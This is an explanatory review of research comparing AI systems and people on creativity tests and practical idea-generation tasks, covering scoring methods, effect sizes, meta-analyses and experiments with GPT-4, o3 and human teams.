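# Can AI outperform humans in creative and innovation tasks? What the evidence says

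## What counts as outperforming people at a creative task?

Creative work is much harder to score than a chess game or a maths exam because it has no single right answer. Two people asked to invent a kitchen gadget, write a ghost story or propose an experiment may produce entirely different work and both do well. Since chatbots such as ChatGPT became widely used at the end of 2022, researchers have run dozens of experiments that give people and AI systems the same creative task and compare the results.

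Published results conflict. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies and found no significant difference between AI and people who worked without it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, found that AI did far better than people. They suggest that their result differs from earlier ones because they set practical problems, used human judges rather than automatic scoring, and tested newer models. Interpreting these results therefore requires knowing what the researchers measured and whom they compared AI with.

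### What "creative" means

Psychologists usually call a product creative when it is both new and useful. Novelty alone is not enough, because a meaningless string of letters may be new without being creative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) points out. For a story or a painting, "useful" means something like "good of its kind". Newton's calculus was creative even though Leibniz also invented it, because Newton did not copy it, so philosophers separate what is new to its maker from what is new in all of history. Most experiments with AI use a looser standard than either and ask judges how new an idea looks to them.

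Some philosophers also require that the maker intended the result. Berys Gaut gives the example of a person who knocks over paints in a studio that happen to spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original picture. The picture is new and valuable, but the person was lucky, not creative. If creativity requires intention, and AI systems have none, then nothing they produce can count as creative. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) argue in *Creativity Reconsidered* for dropping this requirement, because people, including specialists, already call AI systems and even evolution creative without supposing that either intends anything. On their account, creativity is an ability, and visible intention is good evidence of it but not the only possible evidence. The experiments cannot settle this dispute because they compare outputs, but a firm that wants a better bicycle lock can use the results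 whether or not the system understands what it is designing.

### The AI side of the comparison

Most of the systems in these experiments are large language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply to an instruction. An AI agent is a language model that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

A result about one model soon goes out of date, and a paper can be much newer than the model it tested. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' product ideas with ideas that GPT-4 had produced in May 2023. When the same researchers tried more recent models, these produced a more varied set of ideas than the older ones. Results also depend on how people run the model. Hu and colleagues had several copies of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, work on a problem together.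 Their ideas scored 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the copies did not discuss them, and 0.308 when the copies repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones. For o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the choice of procedure made little difference.

### How researchers score creative work

The usual way to judge creative work is to ask people who know the field. In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile formalized this as the consensual assessment technique, which counts a work as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative". As Cseh and Jeffries (2019) describe it in *A Scattered CAT*, researchers give several judges a set of works made for the same task. Each judge works alone and rates the works against one another, without a definition to follow. The researchers then calculate how closely the judges agree,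 with 0.70 as the customary minimum. In comparisons with AI, the rating should also be blind, so that judges aren't told whether a person or an AI made each work.

The result then depends heavily on who the judges are. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 students rate the same 205 short poems. The poets gave an average of 3.09 and the students 4.47. The correlation between the two groups' ratings was only about 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For panels of ten, agreement was 0.80 among poets but only 0.58 among students. Poetry may be an extreme case, since Cseh and Jeffries cite work in which novices and critics ranked films very similarly. Still, a different panel could easily reverse a finding that judges preferred the AI's poems.

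It is also hard to keep judges from knowing whether an idea came from a person or an AI, because AI prose often has a recognisable style. Wording can affect scores too. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that wordier descriptions make an idea seem more creative. Hu and colleagues addressed both problems by having GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea, human or AI, in one plain style at about 100 words. Unlike judges in Amabile's procedure, their five judges trained together first and scored novelty and usefulness separately. Training together increases agreement but makes the judgments somewhat less independent.

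A computer can do the scoring instead. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers based on which words appear near it in a large body of text, so the list for "cat" is more like the list for "dog" than the one for "justice". The best-known test of this kind is the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program usually takes the first seven valid nouns, measures the distance in meaning between every pair, and multiplies the average by 100. Psychologists use the test as a quick measure of divergent thinking, which means producing many varied answers to an open-ended question.

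Asking for a list of unrelated nouns and scoring how far apart their meanings are is a poor way to compare AI with people. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, wrote a simple program that only picks words far apart in meaning. It scored 94.1, against an average of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models they tested beat the random draw. The test measures novelty but not usefulness. Even among people, its link to real achievement is weak. Scores correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with another laboratory test, listing unusual uses for an object, and that test correlates at only about 0.2 with the creative achievements people report. The noun test does have some value,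 because of the word tests Schapiro and colleagues tried, it best predicted how well models do at creative writing. But a headline that AI "beats humans at creativity" deserves little weight if it rests on this test.

For products, researchers can ask likely buyers. Terwiesch and colleagues showed 400 product ideas to college-age Americans, who chose among five answers from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and averaged about 20 answers for each idea. This is almost the reverse of the word test, because it measures whether people want a product and barely measures whether it is new. In the same data, novelty and purchase intent were almost unrelated. Stated intentions also predict sales, but imperfectly, according to *Consumers Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior* (2014), a review of 60 years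 of research.

Real outcomes are the most convincing measure and the rarest. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (2014), Kornish and Ulrich followed ideas from first description to final design to sales, using data from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas sent in by the public. According to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter* (2017), the study covered 160 products, and consumers and product experts unfamiliar with the products rated the original ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude from this work that the average purchase intent of target customers is the best early indicator of later value, so they used it. Sales take years to come in, and few studies of AI have included them. Outcomes arrive sooner in fields that have a checker, an easy and reliable test of whether a result is right, such as a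 program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof.

### The average, the best and the set

As a made-up example, suppose five people each supply one idea for a cycling accessory, an AI supplies five, and a panel scores each idea from 0 to 10.

| People's ideas | Score | AI's ideas | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet that folds flat | 9 | Phone mount with a light | 7 |
| Bell that doubles as a lock | 6 | Phone mount with a charger | 7 |
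| Heated saddle | 5 | Waterproof phone mount | 7 |
| Glove with indicator lights | 3 | Magnetic phone mount | 6 |
| Edible handlebar tape | 2 | Folding phone mount | 6 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **Average** | **6.6** |
| **Best** | **9** | **Best** | **7** |

The AI wins on average, and any one of its ideas would beat or match four of the five human ones. But a firm that will build only one product cares about the best idea, which is the folding helmet from the people's list. A firm that wants several different products to try should also prefer the people's list, because the AI's five ideas are in effect the same idea. Novelty is how far a single idea departs from what already exists, while diversity is how far the ideas in a set differ from one another. Schapiro and colleagues found this difference in GPT-5.4, which had the highest score of any model on the noun test, where each list must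 range widely, but put the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

Comparing only the best results favors the side that made more attempts. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the top AI idea scored 58% higher than the top human idea, but the AI teams had supplied 4,541 ideas and the human teams 341. With 13 times as many attempts, the AI would probably have produced the single best idea even if the two sides had been equally good. Comparing the top 5% of each group removes most of that advantage, and the AI ideas still led, 0.53 to 0.37.

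### Reading an effect size

Studies use different scales, so researchers divide the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. The result is an effect size, written *d*, or *g* when slightly corrected for small samples. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, AI ideas averaged 0.297 for creativity and human ideas 0.151. Dividing the gap of 0.146 by the spread within each group, about 0.097, gives a *d* of 1.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random AI idea would score higher than a random human idea about 86% of the time.

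In the analysis by Holzner and colleagues, people who worked with AI outperformed people who worked without it by a *g* of 0.27. This means that a randomly chosen person from the first group would do better than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58% of the time. The difference between AI alone and people alone was −0.05, which is close to even odds.

A single creativity score can also hide differences between its components. Hu and colleagues calculated creativity by multiplying novelty by usefulness. The AI ideas led by 1.29 on novelty and by a negligible 0.08 on usefulness, so "more creative" here means much more novel and about as useful.

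### Which people?

The "humans" in a headline are often typical people, recruited online or on a campus and paid a small fee, but they may also be the top performers in such a group or trained experts who do the task for a living. In the invented table, the AI beats the typical person, who scores 5, but loses to the inventor of the folding helmet. Unlike a lucky or gifted volunteer, an expert knows what people have already tried and what a factory can make. That knowledge may matter little when the task is to find uses for a brick, but a great deal when it is to redesign a supply chain.

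A team may not be a stronger opponent than an individual. The human teams in the experiment by Hu and colleagues consisted of three or six volunteers, more than half of them students, who had up to 12 minutes to agree on one solution. Teams of six did no better than teams of three. Beating these teams is fair evidence that AI can outperform short group discussions, but little evidence that it can outperform an engineering department with a month to work on the problem.

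AI can also be compared with people who use AI. For many employers this is the comparison that matters, since their staff already have the tools. Holzner and colleagues found that AI was level with unassisted people, and that assisted people were somewhat ahead of unassisted ones. Only a direct comparison can show whether a person with AI beats AI alone, because these two results come from different sets of experiments, with different tasks and judges.

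### From idea to innovation

Innovation is the whole process from a first idea to something people use. Someone has to generate ideas, select which to pursue, execute the chosen one (build the helmet, run the experiment) and get other people to adopt it. An AI could do better than people at one of these stages and worse at the next. If it came up with the folding helmet along with 500 phone mounts and then recommended a phone mount, a firm that followed its advice wouldn't benefit from its advantage in generating ideas.

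Most of the experiments test only idea generation. Judges read a paragraph about a product that does not exist, and their purchase intent is only a rough estimate of adoption that ignores execution. Generation is also the stage where AI has changed costs most. Terwiesch and colleagues cite standard estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each idea in a company, including meetings and travel, while one more idea from a language model costs almost nothing. Prototypes and clinical trials are no cheaper as a result, so the more ideas a firm has, the more important it is to choose well among them.

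## Does AI score higher than people on creativity tests?

Many comparisons of AI with people use short tests that psychologists designed for people. A language model can take such a test in seconds and repeat it hundreds of times, so the samples are very large. The better models usually score at or somewhat above the human average, but the highest-scoring people still do better. How much these results matter depends on whether the tests measure the same ability in a machine as in a person, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

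### How the two main tests work

The noun test described earlier, the Divergent Association Task, requires ten single English nouns and doesn't allow names, technical terms, or objects copied from the room. The distance between two words is close to 0 when they mean nearly the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. As an invented example, suppose "cat" and "dog" are 0.2 apart and each is 0.9 from "justice". The three distances average 0.67, for a score of 67. Replacing "dog" with "gravel", which is 0.85 from "cat" and 0.9 from "justice", raises the score to 88. Most real scores fall between 50 and 100.

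The Alternative Uses Task is older and takes more judgment to score. People list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives building a house as a typical answer and using the brick as a paperweight as a more creative one. Raters usually score how unusual each use is. Some researchers also count the uses or the categories they fall into.

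Scoring by the number of ideas favors AI, which can list a hundred uses in a few seconds, so a fair comparison has to fix the number. In *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 Chinese participants two minutes per object to list uses for a brick and a newspaper. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2023 or 2024, for the same number of uses as each person had listed. Raters scored the answers on a seven-point scale. All three models' uses were more novel than people's, with GPT-4o about 0.6 points ahead. People's uses were more appropriate (more sensible and feasible) than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not significantly more than GPT-4o's.

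### The two largest comparisons

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the noun test. The people came from five English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, and were balanced by age and sex. They had found the test's website through news articles, social media or word of mouth, so they were probably keener on this kind of exercise than most people. Each model took the test 500 times, always in a new conversation. Google's Gemini Pro matched the human average, and GPT-4 scored significantly above it. GPT-4-turbo, a later release, did notably worse than GPT-4.

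The researchers then added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people. That average is much higher than the median, and only about 21% of people reach it if scores follow a bell curve, so the result doesn't mean that half of all people beat every model. Jay Olson, who developed the test, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them". About 28% of people outperformed GPT-4 when its output was set to be as varied as the researchers allowed, a setting at which it averaged 85.6.

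The other large comparison used the same test and found no advantage for AI, even on average. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) first posted their results as *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final paper at the end of 2025. The researchers analyzed lists from 9,198 people and 215,542 responses from models including GPT-4 and DeepSeek, according to a summary by the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025). The AI responses came from repeated runs of the same models, so they give very precise scores for those models but little information about any others.

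*Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the HKU Bulletin, the magazine of the researchers' university, reports that people and AI both averaged about 79. Individual scores ranged from about 35 to 95 for people and from about 70 to 85 for AI. People also used a larger vocabulary. A random sample of 1,000 words from each group's lists contained 577 different words for people and 181 for AI.

A model can beat the average person and still almost never match the best if its scores vary little. Zhuo and colleagues tested 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86 with a standard deviation of 6.58. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth scored above about 89. A hypothetical model that averaged 83 with a standard deviation of 2.5 would beat about 63% of people with its typical list, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its lists would reach 89.

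In early 2025, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the Alternative Uses Task (*Has the creativity of large-language models peaked?*, 2025). Every model beat the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top 10% of people. The same model with the same instructions could produce anything from a below-average answer to an original one, so a comparison based on one or two runs is very unreliable.

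### Why the averages disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in who took the test. In Hubert, Awa and Zabelina's *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024), participants averaged 76.95 on the noun test, about four points below those in Zhuo and colleagues' study. If scores followed a bell curve, GPT-4's 85.6 would beat about 92% of people in the lower-scoring sample but only about 76% in the higher-scoring one. These two teams and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also differed slightly in how many words they scored, which may explain part of the gap.

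A model's score also depends on its temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of each word. In the main comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists. Raising the temperature made it repeat itself less and lifted its score to 85.6. But Wang and colleagues found that models lost coherence as the temperature rose and eventually produced nonsense. Nakajima and colleagues found that higher temperatures raised scores in some model families and lowered them in others.

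Changing the prompt raises scores no more dependably. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored higher when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked them to vary the words' etymology, but lower when asked for opposites, because words such as "light" and "darkness" appear in similar contexts and so count as close in meaning. Scores also fell when Wang and colleagues told models to answer as geniuses such as Leonardo da Vinci, Marie Curie or Steve Jobs. When the researchers repeatedly told models to think more creatively, they began to produce fake answers.

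### What the pooled results can hide

A meta-analysis combines effect sizes from many experiments into one average. Holzner and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2025, took 127 effect sizes from 28 of them, and found an average effect of −0.05 for AI alone against people. Fewer than 28 studies contributed to that figure because some tested only people who had help from AI. Another meta-analysis pooled 17 experiments published between January 2022 and January 2025 and found a small advantage for AI that was not statistically significant. Its initial result favoring AI on originality came from a few studies with very large effects.

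An average near zero can combine large effects in opposite directions. Suppose five experiments with early models give an effect size of −0.5, and five equally large experiments with newer models give +0.4. The average is −0.05, the figure Holzner and colleagues found, even though the newer models in this invented example clearly outscore people.

Holzner and colleagues pooled results from both strong and weak systems. One creative writing study in their pool tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and three small open models from early 2023, Dolly, Alpaca and Koala. The newest OpenAI model they list is GPT-4o. The meta-analysis of 17 experiments offers some evidence that pooling isn't hiding improvement in newer models, since it found no significant difference from people for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when each was analyzed separately. But splitting 17 experiments among three models leaves little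 chance of detecting a difference, and none of this is evidence about models from 2026.

### Have newer models pulled ahead?

AI models have improved slowly or not at all on these two tests. Haase and colleagues found no gain over the 18 to 24 months before their tests in early 2025, and GPT-4 did worse than it had in earlier studies. *CREATE* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for making associations, includes a small comparison of two of OpenAI's cheaper models. GPT-5-mini scored slightly lower for originality than the older GPT-4.1-mini on both the Alternative Uses Task (0.80 versus 0.81) and the noun test (0.82 versus 0.84).

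In the most recent large test, from October 2026, Zhuo and colleagues ran the noun test 700 times on each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-pro. Larger models scored higher, but each further increase in size raised scores by less, and the same was true when the models wrote film synopses. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including a shortage of new text to train on and the later training that makes models better behaved. They had to estimate the sizes of the closed models, so the exact relationship between size and score is uncertain. Size is also only one of the things that change between model generations. GPT-5.4, for instance, got the highest score of any model on Schapiro and colleagues' noun test.

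Recent models compare more favorably with people on other kinds of tests. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), every model's ideas received higher originality ratings than people's, and the 2025 models o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. On the Alternative Uses Task, the result still depends on which people take part. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026), GPT-4o was less original than the more creative group of human participants but more original than the less creative group.

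Little evidence directly compares 2026 models with people. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the Alternative Uses Task to 68 models released up to July 2026, but compared the models only with one another. They found that answers from different companies' models had become more similar, which doesn't show whether any one answer is good.

### Does a high score mean the same thing for a model?

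Psychologists use the noun test to quickly sample how widely a person's thoughts range. Researchers established its link to other creativity tests by studying people, who have limited memories and must make some effort to search them. A model could produce an equally good list of nouns without having the ability that the list indicates in a person.

Models do respond to the instructions, since every model scored lower when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked simply for ten words than when they asked for ten different ones. But Nakajima and colleagues showed that random nouns score as well or better, which is a problem for a test of creativity. They therefore added a cue word that every noun must relate to. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash offered "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition", among others. This requirement brings back something like usefulness. With it, smaller model families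 often scored as the most creative, while the more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and ranged less widely. Zhuo and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking by size, so the order of the models depends on whether the test scores relevance.

The problem also arises with human responses. Beaty and Johnson (2021), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, compared distance in meaning with human ratings of people's word associations. Distance correlated almost perfectly with ratings of novelty but only moderately with ratings of creativity.

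Zhang and colleagues made the most direct attempt to examine what produces the scores, in a set of eight experiments. Four of these compared the models' results with people's. The models found more novel uses for a brick and were better at finding the word that links three others ("cake" for "cream, baking, wedding"). They also did better overall on insight puzzles, such as how two people can play five games of checkers, with no draws, and each win an even number (they weren't playing each other). The models did worse than people only at creative writing.

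The other four experiments examined the steps that are supposed to lead to such results, and the models did worse than people or behaved differently. In the models' chains of associations, each thought was closer in meaning to the earlier ones than in people's chains. The models were less accurate on a task that required seeing a problem in a new way, even though insight puzzles are meant to test this step. People who gave more weight to novelty when judging an idea's creativity gave less to appropriateness, but the models showed no such trade-off. The models also made more errors when picking the most creative idea from a set.

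Zhang and colleagues conclude that "non-creative mechanisms" probably explain the models' good results. This goes further than their data, which show that the models reached good answers in a different way from people. If creativity is an ability, as Pearson and colleagues argue, the models' way may still count as creative. But the difference undermines the tests' validity, because psychologists take a high score on the Alternative Uses Task as a sign of wide-ranging association, and these models scored high despite narrow association. All three models are from 2023 and 2024, and the reasoning models released since may not have the same weaknesses.

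### Have the models seen the test before?

The Alternative Uses Task dates from the 1960s, and researchers have asked people for uses of a brick ever since. Many published answers are online and may be in a model's training data, so a use that seems original to a rater could be one that a student wrote decades ago. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues could not rule out the same problem for the noun test, because companies don't disclose their training data. They recommend new tasks that researchers keep secret until the day of the test.

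There is good evidence that models have learned what the noun test rewards. Nakajima and colleagues told models to list ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score", without explaining the task, and most model families scored higher than with the normal instructions. To do that, they must have learned how the test works from their training data. This doesn't prove that they memorized good lists, but it gives them an advantage that few human volunteers have.

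### Do the scores predict creative work?

More than one study has found a weak link to people's reported achievements. Haase and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.27 between divergent thinking and measures of creativity. This means the tests account for about 7% of the differences between people on those measures (0.27 squared). The rest depends on other things, such as knowledge, persistence and judgment about which ideas to keep.

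The noun test is somewhat better at ranking models against each other. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 on it, and also on an automatic measure of how many different ideas a short text brings together. GPT-4 also beat the average person at listing nouns, but it scored below human writers on haiku and film synopses. The writers were probably more skilled than the volunteers who took the noun test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Even so, a high score on the noun test is a poor reason to prefer a model to a person, though it is a reasonable one for preferring one model to another.

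## Are AI's ideas for products and practical problems better than people's?

Inventing a product or fixing a supply chain is much closer to paid creative work than word tests such as listing unrelated nouns, and AI compares better with people on these practical tasks. In the larger experiments, AI's ideas were on average more attractive to buyers, more valuable or more creative than people's. It is disputed whether they are also more novel and whether AI produces the very best ideas.

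### Why innovators care about the best idea

A company that will develop only one product cares about its best idea, as in the cycling example earlier. Terwiesch and colleagues explain that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average, and how much they vary. More variation means more excellent ideas and more terrible ones, but the company can ignore the terrible ones.

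If quality follows a bell curve and the ideas are independent of one another, a short formula gives the expected quality of the best of N ideas:

expected best = average + standard deviation × e(N)

Here e(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

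If a group of people's ideas average 40 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, their best idea out of 10 should score about 55, their best out of 100 about 65, and their best out of 1,000 about 72. If an AI's ideas average 46 with the same spread, its best idea out of 10 should score 61, and the people would need about 40 ideas to match that. But if the people's standard deviation were 15, their best idea out of 100 would score about 78 and the AI's only 71, even though the AI's average would still be six points higher.

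AI also produces ideas much faster. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Is ChatGPT a Better Entrepreneur Than Most?*, ChatGPT generated 200 product ideas in about 15 minutes, while one person produces about five in that time. Even if the two are equally good on average, the AI's best idea should be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the person's, because the expected best of 200 normally distributed ideas is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean and the expected best of five is about 1.16. The advantage is smaller if the AI's ideas resemble one another, because a near-copy of an earlier idea adds almost no chance of finding a better one.

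### Products for college students

Terwiesch and colleagues compared GPT-4's product ideas with those of 50 MBA students who took a product design course at a US university in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had to think of physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. One suggested a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds down or comes off for walking. The researchers drew 200 ideas at random from the class's pool of several hundred. They then collected 100 ideas from GPT-4 using the same prompt, and another 100 after adding to the prompt six ideas that had scored well in earlier years of the course.

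Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's with the same prompt, and 49.3% for GPT-4's with the examples. The fairest comparison is between the students and GPT-4 without examples. GPT-4's ideas scored higher than the students' across the whole range, from the weakest to the strongest. Of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent, 20 came from GPT-4 with the examples, 15 from GPT-4 without them, and five from students.

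An AI idea was therefore seven times as likely as a student's to rank in the top tenth. Most of that advantage comes from the AI ideas' higher average scores rather than from GPT-4 being especially good at producing outstanding ideas. The three sets had similar spreads. If the standard deviation in each was 10 points, the AI sets' average lead of six to nine points would leave the students with about eight of the top 40 places, compared with the five they got.

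AI writes persuasively, so buyers might have preferred its pitches rather than its products. To check, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style and showed the originals and the rewrites to a new panel. No one saw both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an effect much above 2.3 points, so better writing can't explain a six-point lead. The researchers add that MBA students are unusually well trained in pitching, so GPT-4 might still write better pitches than ordinary people.

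Another panel rated how novel each idea was compared with other products they had seen. The students' ideas scored 40.6%, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4 with the same prompt and 36.1% for GPT-4 with the examples. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and may be partly because the researchers had not asked GPT-4 for novel or creative ideas.

### Teams of AI against teams of people

Hu and colleagues found a far larger lead for AI (the effect size of 1.50 described earlier), and in their experiment the lead came from novelty. They set two social problems (plastic waste and educational inequality), two business problems (fragile supply chains and employees who quit), and two deliberately absurd problems, chosen so that models were unlikely to have seen answers in their training data. The absurd problems were a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry" and a discovery that singing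 in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health.

AI's ideas scored higher than people's on creativity for all six problems. The gap was largest for supply chains (0.33 to 0.13) and smallest for employees who quit (0.28 to 0.18). For singing in the shower, people's ideas were more useful than AI's (0.57 to 0.47), and AI scored higher on creativity only because its ideas were much more novel.

Teamwork explains only part of the lead, since a single copy of GPT-4.1 scored 0.253, against 0.151 for the human teams. The best GPT-4.1 teams reached about 0.3. In the simplest team procedure, the copies each suggested ideas, rated all of them and submitted the highest-rated one. The researchers compared this with four kinds of discussion. The table shows the gain in creativity from each, for GPT-4.1 and for o3 set to reason at length.

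| Procedure | What the copies did | Gain for GPT-4.1 | Gain for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open discussion | Talked freely, after which one copy wrote up a final idea | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Instructed discussion | Took turns to accept the current idea, revise it heavily or replace it | 0.065 | 0.023 |
| Progressive improvement | Proposed five radically new ideas each, then made the most novel ones more useful | 0.084 | 0.002 |
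| Iterative refinement | Proposed one new idea per round and rated it against the current and recent ones, keeping the winner | 0.097 | 0.021 |

GPT-4.1 gained a lot from every procedure except open discussion, while o3 gained little from any. Hu and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model already proposes, criticizes and revises ideas privately before it answers, so a discussion adds little. Without any discussion, o3 teams scored 0.322, higher than GPT-4.1 teams with the best procedure. Scores varied across procedures by 0.096 for GPT-4.1, 0.038 for o3 at low reasoning effort and 0.023 at high effort, so the choice of procedure mattered less the more a model reasoned. This fits the researchers' explanation, though o3 may have had less room to improve. Longer discussions didn't help, so GPT-4.1's gains seem to come from how the copies worked rather than how much they wrote.

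Hu and colleagues listed the ten most creative ideas for each problem, and all 60 came from AI. But AI supplied 93% of the ideas, so about 56 of them would have come from AI even if the two sides had been equally good. The earlier comparison of each side's top 5% is better evidence of an AI lead.

For the number of ideas they contributed, people did better than AI when novelty and usefulness were ranked separately. Human teams took 12 of the 60 places for novelty and 15 of the 60 for usefulness, when about four would be expected on each list. A human solution was more than three times as likely as an AI solution to be among the most novel. AI's advantage at the top was in combining the two qualities. Multiplying the novelty and usefulness scores rewards solutions that are very high on both, and human teams almost never produced one.

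### How hard did the people try?

Hu and colleagues recruited 462 people through university and college mailing lists and a business school's research participant pool. More than half had or were studying for a graduate degree, but the researchers did not select them for knowledge of plastics or supply chains. Everyone received £15 for about an hour, however good their ideas were, so a team lost no money by settling for its first sensible suggestion. The AI teams could continue for 30 or 60 turns. AI's lead would probably be smaller against people with relevant expertise and a reason to care about the result.

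Rewriting every idea in one plain style could also have affected the gap. GPT-4.1 removed brand names, jargon and fancy phrases, which probably made some AI ideas look less impressive. But it had also produced many of the AI ideas, and it may summarize its own work more faithfully than a strange suggestion from a human team, which could end up sounding more ordinary than it was. It was also told to shorten long ideas and keep short ones at about their original length, so human ideas that lacked detail still lacked it. In Terwiesch and colleagues' test, rewriting barely changed the scores, which suggests that it can't explain a gap as large as 1.50. But that test measured purchase intent, and most of the gap here is in novelty.

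### A crowd with a prize to win

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, gave people a stronger incentive to do well. From January to May 2023 they ran a public contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which aims to eliminate waste by reusing resources. Entrants received $10 each, and the best overall idea won $1,000. After removing blank and off-topic entries, the researchers had 125 left. They also had GPT-4 generate 730 ideas for about four cents each. They then had 300 raters score 54 of the human ideas and 180 of GPT-4's. The raters were screened for interest in the circular economy and for work experience or knowledge of it.

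GPT-4's ideas scored higher than the crowd's for strategic viability, environmental value, financial value and overall quality, but lower for novelty, both on average and among the most novel ideas. The researchers describe the AI's ideas as joint human-AI work because one of the researchers designed the prompts. The overall quality result deserves some caution because raters earned an extra dollar each time their quality score matched the most common one. This rewarded them for guessing what others would think, which may have favored conventional ideas.

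The averages were close. In Boussioux and colleagues' 2023 draft, the crowd averaged 3.51 for novelty on a five-point scale and GPT-4 averaged 3.39. This gap is statistically significant in the main analysis, which allows for differences between raters, but not in a simple comparison of the two sets. For value, which combines the environmental and financial scores, GPT-4 averaged 3.52 and the crowd 3.35. The crowd's ideas varied more, with standard deviations of 0.51 for novelty and 0.34 for value, compared with 0.37 and 0.23 for GPT-4's. Putting these figures into the best-of-N formula gives the following estimates.

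| | Novelty, crowd | Novelty, GPT-4 | Value, crowd | Value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average idea | 3.51 | 3.39 | 3.35 | 3.52 |
| Best of 10 | 4.30 | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Best of 100 | 4.79 | 4.32 | 4.20 | 4.10 |

On these estimates, GPT-4's lead in value disappears by the tenth idea, and the crowd's lead in novelty grows. The actual ratings fit this fairly well. GPT-4's ideas were 7.4 percentage points less likely than the crowd's to get the highest novelty rating, and about equally likely to get the highest ratings for value. The formula probably overstates how well the crowd does on value, because part of the crowd's wider spread came from unusually poor ideas.

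It also assumes that the company collects equal numbers of ideas from each source, which makes little sense when 1,000 GPT-4 ideas would cost about $37. The best of those 1,000 should score about 4.26 for value, slightly above the best of 100 from the crowd. For novelty, the best should score about 4.59, still below the crowd's best of 100. In 2023, a firm that wanted a valuable proposal could reasonably have used GPT-4, but one that wanted a novel idea had good reason to pay for a crowd.

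### Why the findings on novelty conflict

In both 2023 tests of GPT-4, its ideas were about a third of a standard deviation less novel than people's. Hu and colleagues, however, found that AI's ideas were much more novel, as did a smaller study of packaging. *Comparing the Ideation Quality of Humans With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Bilgram, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT with professionals, who should have been harder to beat than students or volunteers. ChatGPT's ideas scored higher for novelty and customer benefit and about the same for feasibility, and they made up most of the top-scoring ideas.

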